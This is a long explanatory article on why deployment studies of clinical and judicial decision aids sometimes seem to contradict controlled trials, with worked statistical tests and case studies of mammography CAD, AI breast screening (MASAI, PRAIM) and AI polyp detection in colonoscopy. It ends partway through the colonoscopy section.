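# When deployment data contradict controlled trials of decision aids

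## Trials, deployment studies and what counts as a contradiction

Soleymanjahi, Huebner and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Polyp Detection*, pooled 44 randomised trials and found that doctors detected precancerous polyps in more patients when software marked suspicious spots on the colonoscopy screen. But when Stanford's health system put such software into its largest outpatient endoscopy unit for three months in 2022, its doctors found no more of these polyps than before. Ladabaum, Shepard and colleagues (2023), who ran the Stanford study, wrote in *Computer-aided Detection of Polyps Does Not Improve Colonoscopist Performance* that their results "contrast sharply" with those of randomised trials.

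A decision aid is a tool that gives advice, a warning or a score to a person who makes the final decision. Examples include polyp software, hospital alerts and risk scores that judges see before setting bail. These aids are studied in controlled evaluations, where the evaluator sets the conditions, and in deployment studies, which follow the aid in routine use, usually without random assignment. Controlled evaluations range from scoring past records to randomised trials. A reversal occurs when a later study changes the conclusion about whether an aid helps, in either direction. A fair number of reversals turn out to involve no contradiction.

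### What an aid can change

A decision aid can be accurate without changing anyone's decision, and it can change decisions without improving outcomes. Studies therefore need to measure accuracy, decisions and outcomes separately.

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a tool flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the tool scores a random true case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases. Unlike the other three measures of accuracy, it depends on how common the condition is. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) describes a glaucoma detector in Australian general practice with an AUC of 0.80, a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity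 of 94.6%. At that sensitivity and specificity, about 39% of flagged patients would have glaucoma in a clinic where 5% of all patients have it, compared with about 11% in a clinic where 1% do.

Measuring decisions requires observing what people do with the aid's output, including their overrides (decisions that depart from its recommendation). Ben-Michael and Greiner (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compare a human alone, a human with AI and the AI alone. In a randomised trial of a pretrial risk score, they found that the score's recommendations did not make judges' cash-bail decisions more accurate.

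Outcomes, meaning what happens to people afterwards, tend to change least. Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, pooled 122 controlled trials covering 1.2 million patients. The aids raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points. In the 30 trials that also reported clinical endpoints, the share of patients who reached a target rose by a median of 0.3 percentage points. That target was often a surrogate outcome, which stands in for the outcome people care about, as controlled blood pressure does for avoided strokes and polyp detection does for prevented cancers. Of the ten studies of AI aids that Jain and colleagues appraised, only two were trials that measured outcomes important to patients, and neither found a benefit.

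Radiologists have had a formal version of this distinction since 1991, when Fryback and Thornbury set out six levels of efficacy for medical imaging. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* describes the levels as rising from technical performance through diagnostic accuracy to costs and benefits for society. In *Radiology AI Deployment and Assessment Rubric (RADAR)*, Boverhof, Redekop and colleagues (2024) added a seventh, "local efficacy", because evidence from the first six may not carry over to a particular hospital. Success at a lower level is necessary for success at a higher one but does not guarantee it.

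### Controlled evaluations

The weakest test is retrospective validation, in which an evaluator scores the tool's predictions on past records and nobody acts on the predictions. It can establish accuracy for the kind of people in the records, but not what a doctor or judge would do with the output. An accuracy figure can also leave out cases the tool could not handle. Even in the glaucoma study, which recruited live patients, the software could analyse images from only 277 of 414 patients.

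In a reader study, clinicians interpret a prepared set of cases with and without the aid. This can show that the aid improves their readings of that set, but the readers know that no patient's care depends on their answers and may read differently than they would in the clinic. In the laboratory study *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, five radiologists read 200 screening cases. With no limit on recalls, they recalled between 18.5% and 34.0% of the women for further tests, against a benchmark of 10% for first screens in Australian practice. They may have expected many cancers in the test set, and they lacked the clinical history and earlier images that they would have had at work.

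A randomised trial assigns the aid to people, sites or periods at random. This is done to remove confounding, which is a difference between the compared groups, other than the aid, that also affects the outcome. If the keenest doctors adopt an aid first, for example, the effect of their keenness will look like an effect of the aid in a simple comparison. Random assignment balances such differences on average, including those nobody recorded. A randomised trial can therefore establish that the aid caused a change among the people enrolled. The aid may not have the same effect elsewhere, particularly if the trial had strict entry rules.

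The simplest trial randomises individual patients. This is a problem for decision aids because the same doctor treats both groups and may apply what they learn from the aid to the control patients. *IMplementing Predictive Analytics towards efficient COPD Treatments (IMPACT)*, the protocol for a trial in chronic lung disease, gives this as a reason never to randomise individual patients when testing prediction tools. That rule is probably too strict for polyp-detection software, which marks a spot only while it is on, but it fits a risk score well.

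A cluster trial randomises whole groups, such as all the patients of one clinician, practice or hospital, instead of individuals. Of the 129 trials that Kwan and colleagues collected, 113 were cluster trials. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested a language-model assistant in Kenya by randomising 103 clinicians rather than their 9,691 patients. *Improving Musculoskeletal Care Quality With a Web-Based Clinical Decision Support System* reports a trial that randomised 19 British general practices, because every clinician in a practice could open the tool once the practice had it.

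Clustering reduces precision because one clinician's patients resemble each other, so each adds less information than an independent patient would. Statisticians express the loss as a design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per cluster and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clusters. The Kenyan trial averaged 94 patients per clinician. If ρ were 0.01, an illustrative value, the design effect would be 1.93, and the trial's 9,691 patients would provide about as much information as 5,000 independent ones. Analysts who ignore clustering report confidence intervals that are too narrow, a mistake that Kwan and colleagues found in 18 of the 113.

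When the people in charge are unwilling to leave half their sites without a tool, they can use a stepped-wedge trial, in which every site eventually gets the aid and only the order is randomised. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* describes such a roll-out of stroke-detection software across four hospitals in the Houston area. Hemming, Taljaard and Grimshaw (2019), in *Introducing the new CONSORT extension for stepped-wedge cluster randomised trials*, warn that this design confounds the aid's effect with time. Observations with the aid come later, on average, than those without it, so a general improvement over the same months will look like an effect of the aid unless the analyst models calendar time. With only four hospitals to randomise, the Houston estimate depends heavily on that model.

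### Studies of routine use

The simplest deployment design is the before-after comparison. *A retrospective cohort study evaluating the impact of computer-aided detection* reports that three endoscopists at a rural centre found adenomas (precancerous polyps) in 30.1% of colonoscopies before they had the software and in 35.8% afterwards. This design can show that the rate rose but not why, since anything else that changed in the same months could also explain the rise.

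Difference-in-differences deals with part of this. The analyst takes the change over time at the sites that introduced the aid and subtracts the change over the same period at sites that did not:

effect = (aid sites after − aid sites before) − (control sites after − control sites before)

Ladabaum and colleagues used five other endoscopy units as controls. At the unit with the software, detection fell from 41.8% to 40.1%, which looks like slight harm in a before-after comparison. Their adjusted estimate still slightly favoured the software, which implies that detection fell further at the control units. The method assumes that detection would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the software, and nobody can check this directly.

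In a matched cohort study, the analyst pairs people who got the aid with similar people who did not. Matching is often on a propensity score, the estimated probability that someone with given recorded characteristics would get the aid. *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice* used matching at a single centre and, unlike the Stanford team, found a gain in adenoma detection. Cohort studies can cover large numbers of ordinary patients for a long time, and they dominate the field. Boverhof and colleagues cite a review in which 98% of clinical questions about radiology AI relied on them. But matching balances only recorded characteristics, so if doctors switch the software on for some patients because of a hunch that isn't in the records, the comparison stays confounded.

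A study can use random assignment under routine conditions. The Kenyan trial, for example, was randomised and took place in working clinics. The Stanford team called their study a "pragmatic implementation trial" although it had no random assignment, so the word "trial" in a title doesn't mean that a study was randomised.

### Four patterns that pass for reversals

- A tool's accuracy falls at a new site. Its developer reports a high AUC on one hospital's records, and another hospital gets a lower one. This concerns the output alone; nobody need have measured a decision or an outcome.
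- A positive trial comes first, and deployment results are then null or harmful. The colonoscopy results look like this.
- Positive deployment results come first, and a trial is then null. The Kenyan trial followed an encouraging study of a nearly identical assistant in the same network of clinics.
- A forecast of a policy's effect fails. An analyst takes a risk score's accuracy on past records, assumes that judges will follow it, and projects how many fewer people will sit in jail. If judges override the score, the projected change does not arrive. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and machine*, reviewed the evidence on such tools and concluded that they have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

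A drop in accuracy and a failed forecast can both matter a great deal in practice, but neither is a conflict between two measured effects of an aid on people. A forecast can fail even when the accuracy figure it was based on was correct.

### The test for a real contradiction

Two studies contradict each other only if they make the same comparison, measure the same outcome, and produce estimates that differ by more than chance would explain.

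The comparison is easy to get wrong. Jain and colleagues describe a trial of a program that searches health records for signs of dementia. The program did not raise the rate of new diagnoses on its own (10.3% of patients, against 12.4% under usual care), but it raised the rate to 15.4% when combined with a patient questionnaire. If two teams had published those results separately, readers could have mistaken them for a reversal.

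The two Kenyan studies don't count as a contradiction because their differing results concern different outcomes. The earlier study, of about 40,000 visits, reported better documentation and fewer errors with the assistant. The trial had a null result for treatment failure within 14 days. Experts who rated clinicians' notes in the trial also found them better with the assistant, so the two studies agree on documentation.

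That leaves chance. The usual measure of effect is the risk ratio, the rate of an outcome with the aid divided by the rate without it, so that 1 means no effect. Around it researchers put a 95% confidence interval, a range constructed so that it would contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies. By convention a result is "statistically significant" if the interval excludes 1. Altman and Bland (2003), in *Interaction revisited*, show how to compare two risk ratios, RR₁ and RR₂, from nothing more than the published figures. The work is on the scale of natural logarithms (ln):

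1. For each study, SE = [ln(upper limit) − ln(lower limit)] / (2 × 1.96), where SE is the standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty.
2. The difference is d = ln(RR₁) − ln(RR₂), and its standard error is SE(d) = √(SE₁² + SE₂²).
3. The ratio of the two risk ratios is exp(d) = RR₁ / RR₂, with a 95% interval from exp(d − 1.96 × SE(d)) to exp(d + 1.96 × SE(d)).

If that last interval excludes 1, the two results differ by more than chance readily explains. Altman and Bland's example is hormone replacement therapy and bone fractures. Trials in younger women gave a risk ratio of 0.67 (0.46 to 0.98), and trials in older women gave 0.88 (0.71 to 1.08). Although only the first result is significant, the data give no good evidence that the effects differ, because d is −0.273 with a standard error of 0.221, so the ratio is 0.76 with an interval from 0.49 to 1.17, which includes 1.

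Gelman (2005), in *The difference*, compares two experiments with estimated effects of 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first effect is statistically significant and the second is not. But the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of 14.1, so chance could easily explain it. A significance test compares each estimate with zero, so one estimate can be significant and the other not even when the two are quite close. A significant result in a trial and a non-significant one in a deployment study are therefore not evidence of a contradiction.

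Checking whether the two 95% confidence intervals overlap does not work either, because they can overlap even when the estimates differ significantly. If the two standard errors are equal, the difference is significant at the 5% level once the estimates are 2.77 standard errors apart, but the intervals overlap until they are 3.92 apart.

The formula requires large, independent samples, so it cannot compare a subgroup with the whole study that contains it. Both results must also be the same kind of ratio. Many papers report odds ratios, where the odds are the number of people with the outcome divided by the number without it. For common outcomes, an odds ratio (OR) is further from 1 than the risk ratio (RR). The conversion is RR = OR / (1 − p + p × OR), where p is the outcome rate without the aid, and it is only approximate for adjusted figures. After conversion, dividing the Stanford result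 by the pooled result of the colonoscopy trials gives about 0.89, with an interval from roughly 0.74 to 1.07, so the sharp contrast between them is compatible with chance.

A difference that could be due to chance does not show that the Stanford result agrees with the trials. Tests of this kind have little power, as Altman and Bland stress, and an interval that wide is also compatible with a real and sizeable shortfall at Stanford. The test can also exaggerate a conflict, because a pooled estimate is an average over many sites and its narrow interval is a poor guide to how much they vary. Kwan and colleagues found an average gain of 5.8 points in recommended care, but the top quarter of trials reported gains of 10 to 62 points. Where effects vary that much, a single hospital can see no benefit, and even differ significantly from the average, without casting doubt on the trials.

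## Computer-aided detection in breast screening

Radiologists have used two generations of software that searches mammograms (breast X-rays) for cancer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the older generation in 1998, and within ten years American radiologists used it on most screening mammograms covered by Medicare, the public insurer for older people. Studies of routine use then found no benefit. The current generation, built on deep learning, has done better so far. In a large randomised trial and an even larger deployment study, radiologists found more cancers with it than without it.

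### Marks on a mammogram

The older software searched a digitised mammogram for masses and tiny specks of calcium (microcalcifications) and marked anything suspicious. The radiologist read the images unaided, then displayed the marks and accepted or dismissed each one. A mark had no effect unless the radiologist acted on it by recalling the woman for further tests.

The FDA approved the software after promising results on test sets. Researchers collected mammograms from women whose cancers radiologists had missed, and counted how many of those cancers the software marked. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection*, a later reader study with a similar design, used 120 old mammograms that radiologists had passed as normal, 31 of them from women who developed cancer before their next screen. The software marked the cancer in 16 of the 31, but it also marked 73 of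 the 89 cancer-free cases. When 19 radiologists read the set, the marks raised their sensitivity from 32.2% to 42.1%, but also raised the share of healthy women they would have recalled from 16.9% to 23.9%.

The best-known clinical evidence came from a community breast centre in Plano, Texas, where Freer and Ulissey studied 12,860 women over a year and published the results in 2001. A radiologist recorded a reading without the software, then looked at the software's marks and revised it. The marks increased the number of cancers detected by 19.5%, while the recall rate rose only from 6.5% to 7.7%. The percentage is based on only 49 cancers, eight of which were found only through the software, according to *Microcalcifications can't escape CAD-enhanced mammography*, the radiology news site AuntMinnie's account of the conference talk.

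The study had no separate control group. Each radiologist's unaided reading served as the control, but the radiologist knew during that reading that the software's marks would follow. When Freer presented the results in 2000, Robert Nishikawa of the University of Chicago suggested that the readers might have passed over microcalcifications because they expected the software to catch them. If so, a radiologist working without the software would have found some of the eight cancers credited to it. The design also favours the software because marks that appear after a reading can easily add a cancer to the count but can hardly remove one. *Screening mammograms* (2006) reports a similar study of 21,349 mammograms. The software again added eight cancers, but to 105 rather than 41, a gain of only 7.6%.

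Medicare raised its payment for the software in 2002, the year after the Texas results appeared. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) report in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* that radiologists used the software on less than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001. By 2008 they used it on 74% of those in the Medicare population, and the cost eventually passed $400 million a year.

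### Results from ordinary clinics

Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, led the first large study of the software in community practice, published in 2007. His team collected 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. At the seven facilities that introduced the software during that time, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and the biopsy rate rose by 19.7%. Radiologists there detected 4.15 cancers per 1,000 mammograms before adopting the software and 4.20 after. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but the increase could easily be due to chance.

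The seven facilities started with a lower recall rate than the 36 that never bought the software, so it might have risen towards the average anyway. But it went from 10.1% to 13.2%, well past the 11.2% at the other facilities, while the women and the radiologists stayed much the same. The US National Institutes of Health announcement, *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007), points to a likely cause, which is that radiologists had to consider about 2,000 false marks for every mark on a real cancer. Fenton's team estimated that there were 156 false recalls and 14 unnecessary biopsies for each additional cancer detected, and even that estimate appears to depend on the uncertain rise in sensitivity being real.

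Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), which is confined to the milk ducts and may never become dangerous, also rose from 28.1% to 37.4% of detected cancers. This rise is consistent with the software being better at marking calcium specks than masses.

Radiologists and manufacturers objected strongly. Yee (2008), in *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*, reports the main complaints. Only seven facilities had used the software, and they had used it on only 7% of the mammograms in the study. Different radiologists had read mammograms with and without it. Those who used it were beginners, with an average of 821 examinations' experience.

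The complaint about small numbers is fair for cancer detection, because only 156 women with cancer had mammograms read with the software. A rough calculation from the published counts gives a detection ratio of 1.01 (95% interval 0.83 to 1.24), so the data don't rule out the 20% gain reported in Texas. The complaint is much weaker for the rise in false alarms, which Fenton's team measured on about 31,000 mammograms of women without cancer, though at only seven facilities. The team had also partly addressed the complaint about beginners. When they left out each facility's first three months with the software, the loss of specificity became slightly larger.

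Matthew Gromet, a radiologist in Charlotte, North Carolina, published a rebuttal in 2008. His practice had switched in 2003 from two readers per mammogram to one reader with the software, and its nine radiologists had used it on an average of 13,201 examinations. Yee reports that their sensitivity was 90.4% with the software, compared with 81.4% for the first of the two readers in the earlier years.

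Despite this large apparent gain in sensitivity, the detection rate barely moved, from 4.12 to 4.20 per 1,000. Both results can be right only if the practice knew of fewer cancers in the later period, about 4.6 per 1,000 mammograms instead of 5.1. A plausible reason is that, while the practice had two readers, the second exposed cancers that the first had missed. After 2003 there was no second reader to do this, so an overlooked cancer counted as a miss only if it surfaced during follow-up. Much of the apparent gain may therefore come from how Gromet's practice counted misses.

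Lehman and colleagues compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with computer-aided detection software and 129,807 read without it, from 66 facilities between 2003 and 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%. Radiologists detected 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference. If we ignore the clustering of mammograms by radiologist, the ratio of the detection rate with the software to the rate without it lies between roughly 0.91 and 1.10, so a 20% gain is very unlikely.

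Lehman's team could also answer the objection that different radiologists were being compared, because 107 of theirs had read mammograms both with and without the software. Those radiologists had a sensitivity of 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it, possibly because they were less vigilant about areas the software hadn't marked. Lehman and colleagues cite a reader study in which radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal when the software had left it unmarked.

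They also rightly advise caution about this result. It comes from a subgroup, and the confidence interval for its odds ratio of 0.53 is 0.29 to 0.97, which nearly includes 1. The typical radiologist in the group used the software for 93% of mammograms, so the unaided readings are a small and possibly unusual selection.

Like Fenton's study, Lehman's later one found no clear gain in detection and more DCIS with the software. But it did not find the fall in specificity that had been Fenton's clearest evidence of harm. Perhaps radiologists had learned to dismiss the software's marks. If people ignore an aid's advice, it will cause few false alarms and find few extra cancers. According to Imaging Technology News (2015), Fenton argued in an editorial published alongside Lehman's study that Medicare should stop paying for the software.

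### One reader or two

The strongest trial evidence for the older software came from Britain, ten years after the FDA's approval. *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) reports the CADET II trial. One reader with the software detected almost as many cancers as two readers without it, and recalled slightly more women.

In at least 12 European countries, two radiologists read each mammogram, whereas American clinics mostly rely on one. A British screening programme wanted to know whether software could replace the second reader. Four years later, Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012) were still asking that question in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*. Equal detection counted as success in CADET II because the software was meant to replace a reader. American clinics had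 no second reader to replace and needed to know whether a lone reader did better with the software than without it, so the same finding counted as failure in Lehman's study.

This accounts for much of the contradiction, though perhaps not all of it. Gilbert and colleagues cite estimates that a second reader raises detection by 4 to 14%. If one reader with the software detects as many cancers as two readers, and two readers detect about 10% more than one, then the software should raise a lone reader's detection by about 10%. An increase that large is at the very edge of the range consistent with Lehman's data. The inference is shaky because it combines results from different countries. British readers recall far fewer women than American readers, so they may have overlooked more cancers that the software could point out.

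A trial that randomised single readers to work with or without the software would have settled the question. Lehman and colleagues list no such trial in their survey of the evidence, and Gromet thought one would be hard to justify ethically. The deployment studies were probably right about American practice. They contradicted only test sets and small studies in which radiologists served as their own controls, and no randomised trial had addressed the same question.

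### A trial and a deployment study that agree

The older software looked for image features that engineers had chosen, whereas current AI learns which features to look for from large collections of mammograms with known outcomes. Its main test is MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*). Radiologists also had the AI's help in spotting suspicious areas. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

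*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) sets out the trial's successive analyses. Radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, a ratio of 1.29 (1.09 to 1.51), and AI reduced the number of readings by 44%. The higher detection rate did not establish whether the extra cancers mattered, because overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm, also raises the rate.

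Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen. They offer a partial check on AI-supported screening, because there should be fewer of them if AI picks up dangerous cancers early. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial's protocol allowed for a rate up to 20% higher with AI, so AI-supported reading counted as no worse than standard reading, but the trial did not show that it prevents interval cancers.

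Gommers and colleagues also report higher sensitivity, 80.5% against 73.8%, with specificity at 98.5% in both groups. The sensitivity figures are not fully independent of the detection figures, because sensitivity rises whenever screening finds more cancers, including harmless ones. With 6.4 detected cancers per 1,000 and no reduction in interval cancers, sensitivity would still have been about 78%.

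AI added 1.4 detected cancers per 1,000 women and may have reduced interval cancers by 0.2 per 1,000. The rest of the added cancers could be ones that the next screen would have found, or ones that would never have caused harm. Some evidence suggests that the extra detection is useful. Sensitivity was higher for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, and the AI group had 75 invasive interval cancers against 89 in the control group. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, takes it as a sign of real benefit that most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and node-negative. That is reasonable, but small invasive tumours can also be overdiagnosed.

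The main deployment study is PRAIM, which followed 463,094 women at 12 screening sites in Germany. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) reported it in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each could choose, case by case, whether to use a viewer with AI. The AI tagged more than half of the examinations as normal. When a radiologist judged an examination normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert appeared with the suspect area outlined. Radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, a gain of 17.6% (5.7% to 30.8%).

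Those figures are adjusted; the crude rates were 6.4 and 6.0. Radiologists could see the "normal" tags in their worklists, and some read the tagged cases with AI, then switched to their usual software for the rest. That left fewer cancers to find in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues called this a "severe selection bias" and changed their analysis plan, weighting the examinations so that both groups had the same mix of readers and tags.

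Before the weighting, radiologists recalled more women with AI than without it (44.5 versus 38.4 per 1,000), but after the weighting they recalled slightly fewer (37.4 versus 38.3). The team checked the method with a sham intervention that mimicked the same reading habits and should have shown little or no difference. The estimated difference was 0.8%, but the interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the check does not rule out a moderate bias. Some members of the team work for Vara, the company that makes the software.

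After safety-net alerts, radiologists found 204 cancers in examinations they had first judged normal, or 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group. This figure does not depend on the weighting. The other radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway, and Nishikawa's objection still applies, since a radiologist who expects an alert may take less care. Even so, the count makes it unlikely that the whole gain is an artefact. The kind of cancer found is a bigger worry, because DCIS accounted for 0.6 of the 1.0 extra cancers per 1,000 women and the rise in invasive cancers could be due to chance.

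Dividing the detection ratio from the MASAI trial by the one from PRAIM, the German study, gives 1.10, with an interval from 0.90 to 1.33, so the two results pass the test for consistency. Their comparisons differed slightly, because most women in MASAI's AI group had one reader and everyone in PRAIM had two.

Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, are more suspicious of the observational evidence. In their systematic review, published that September, they found a pooled detection ratio of 1.22 (1.08 to 1.37) in five non-randomised studies, including PRAIM, and 1.13 (0.83 to 1.55) in three randomised or paired studies. The weaker designs gave the larger and more precise gain, which is what confounding would produce.

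They are right to distrust the individual studies, but the comparison of averages is poor evidence of bias. The figure of 1.13 combines MASAI with a Korean study of single readers and a Stockholm study in which AI replaced one of two radiologists. In the Stockholm study, finding as many cancers as before counted as success. Ciurescu and colleagues themselves advise against using the combined figure. MASAI is the only one of the three that randomised women to different kinds of reading, and its ratio of 1.29 is higher than the observational average.

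Some observational studies are far weaker than PRAIM. Sandler Rahat, Friehmann and colleagues (2025), in *Early Results of Using AI in Mammography Screening for Breast Cancer*, report that detection at an Israeli breast unit rose from 6.2 per 1,000 in 2019 to 9.3 in 2021, the first year with AI. About half of those mammograms were diagnostic examinations, not screening. Among women aged 50 to 74, the group that Israel invites for screening, the rate fell from 3.2 to 1.8, but these figures are based on only a handful of cancers a year. The team also could not tell how often the radiologists had used the AI, so neither change is good evidence of the software's effect.

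### A threshold that did not travel

An AI reader produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a woman is recalled. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested how well a threshold chosen using old records works in live clinics. They first ran Google's system on past mammograms from 115,973 women in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Its sensitivity was 54.1%, against 43.7% for the first human reader. Both figures are low because the team counted every cancer found in the following 39 months. Specificity was 94.3% for the AI and 95.2% for the human.

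The team then connected the system to 12 London screening sites, where it scored 9,266 new examinations without influencing anyone's care. In the first two weeks, the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one of the two services that ran these sites, compared with 3.8% for the first human reader. At the other service, the figures were 12.3% and 5.3%. The team had aimed to keep the AI's recall rate within two percentage points of the human reader's, so they reset the threshold. The AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, compared with 4.7% for the human readers at both services, so only one service met the target.

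The AI distinguished cancers from healthy tissue as well in the live run as in the old records, with an AUC for individual breasts of 0.98 in both. But its scores had shifted. Kelly and colleagues had set the threshold on mammograms about eight years older than the new ones, and clinics had since bought different machines. Even in the old records, the AI recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one. The human readers had also begun recalling a smaller share of women.

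Other British data show how large such shifts can be. In a regional programme described by Ciurescu and colleagues, the vendor's standard threshold produced a recall rate of 48.3%. Local calibration cut the rate to 13.0%, but a software upgrade to the mammography machines then roughly tripled it. This is a failure of transfer rather than a reversal, but a programme that had switched the system on because of the retrospective result would have had a serious problem within days.

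### Why the newer software may have done better

The most likely reason is that current AI raises far fewer false alarms, so radiologists can take its alerts seriously. The Texas radiologists had to consider 2.8 marks per woman. Lehman calculated that even if the older software had found one extra cancer per 1,000 women, as its most optimistic supporters believed, radiologists would have had to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find it. In PRAIM, the safety net showed an alert in 0.9% of examinations, and about one alert in eleven led to a cancer diagnosis.

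The setting probably helps too. In the German programme, radiologists discuss suspicious cases in a consensus conference before recalling the woman, so they have a chance to discard the AI's mistakes. In MASAI, the AI also determined how many people read each mammogram, so part of its effect came from directing radiologists' attention rather than from marking images. Most of the good results come from European programmes that normally use two readers. The older software failed with single readers in the United States, where evidence on current AI is still limited.

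Laboratory tests still tend to overstate the software's performance. According to *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Breast Imaging, AI had an AUC of 0.87 against radiologists' 0.81 in reader studies of standard mammograms, but it was only about as good as radiologists when compared with their original readings of consecutive screening patients. The newer software has a better record largely because researchers tested it in a randomised trial within a working screening programme, which nobody did for the older software in American practice.

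Nobody has yet measured whether AI-supported screening prevents deaths from breast cancer, or how much overdiagnosis it causes. Sánchez notes that neither was an endpoint in any of MASAI's analyses. The effect of long-term use on radiologists, including any loss of unaided skill, is also unknown. PRAIM's data on interval cancers are still to come. Ciurescu and colleagues found two randomised trials that had enrolled participants but not reported results, one in Norway with 150,000 women and one in the United States with 400,000. The American trial should show whether AI helps in the United States, where the older software did not.

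## AI polyp detection in colonoscopy

Unlike the older mammography software, polyp-detection software has evidence from randomised trials. In most trials, doctors found precancerous polyps in more patients when they used the software, but several later studies of routine use found no gain. The pooled results of the two kinds of study are compatible, although the results for one widely used device are harder to reconcile. A Polish study from 2025 also raises the possibility that the trials' control groups made the software look better than it was.

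### Boxes on live video

An endoscopist (a doctor who performs colonoscopies) passes a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then inspects the bowel wall while withdrawing it. The software analyses the live video and draws a coloured box around anything that resembles a polyp. Some systems also play a sound. The Korean system in *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice* draws a box when the estimated probability of a polyp exceeds 0.5. The endoscopist decides whether the marked spot is a polyp and whether to remove it. The software can mark only what the camera shows, so it cannot mark a polyp hidden behind a fold.

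Endoscopists miss about a quarter of adenomas, according to studies of back-to-back examinations cited in *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues, 2025). The usual measure of their performance is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. This rate is a surrogate for prevented cancers. Most bowel cancers grow from adenomas over many years, so a trial that counted cancers would have to follow a very large number of people for a decade, whereas a pathologist can confirm an adenoma within days.

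The evidence linking the surrogate, detection rate, to cancer comes from comparing doctors. Spadaccini and colleagues describe a study of 314,872 colonoscopies by 136 gastroenterologists, whose detection rates ranged from 7.4% to 52.5%. Patients whose doctors were in the top fifth had a 48% lower risk of cancer appearing before their next examination than patients whose doctors were in the bottom fifth. Each extra percentage point of detection was associated with a 3% lower risk.

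Software may reduce cancer by less than that figure suggests. A doctor with a high detection rate is probably careful in general and finds dangerous polyps as well as harmless ones, but software could raise the rate mainly by adding tiny polyps that would never have become cancers. The polyps that matter most are advanced adenomas, which are large or look more like cancer under the microscope. In the trials that Soleymanjahi and colleagues pooled, endoscopists found 0.16 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy with the software and 0.15 without it, a difference that chance could explain. The share of patients with at least one advanced lesion did rise, from 11.5% to 12.7% (risk ratio 1.16, interval 1.02 to 1.32), so at least some of the extra detections probably matter.

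### Forty-four trials and two more

Across those 44 trials, the adenoma detection rate was 36.7% without the software and 44.7% with it, a risk ratio of 1.21 (1.15 to 1.28). In some trials, each patient was examined twice in a row to count the adenomas that the first examination missed. The software reduced the share missed from 35.3% to 16.1%, which shows that it points out adenomas that endoscopists overlook.

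The gain in detection varies widely between trials. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* (Shinozaki, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) lists 48 trials with 38,986 patients. Detection was 8% without the software and 17% with it in one Chinese trial, 62% and 65% in a Spanish trial of 3,213 patients, and 55% and 51% in a Japanese trial of about 1,000. The direction of the measured difference can therefore vary even among randomised trials.

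Two trials published in April 2026 also found smaller effects. In *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) randomised patients at four Taiwanese hospitals with unusually high detection rates. Endoscopists found adenomas in 58.5% of patients with the software and 53.3% without it, a difference of 5.2 percentage points (−0.1 to 10.5). Among endoscopists who had done fewer than 2,000 colonoscopies, the rate was 58.0% with the software and 47.9% without it, while more experienced endoscopists showed no significant gain. The extra adenomas were mostly 5 mm or smaller.

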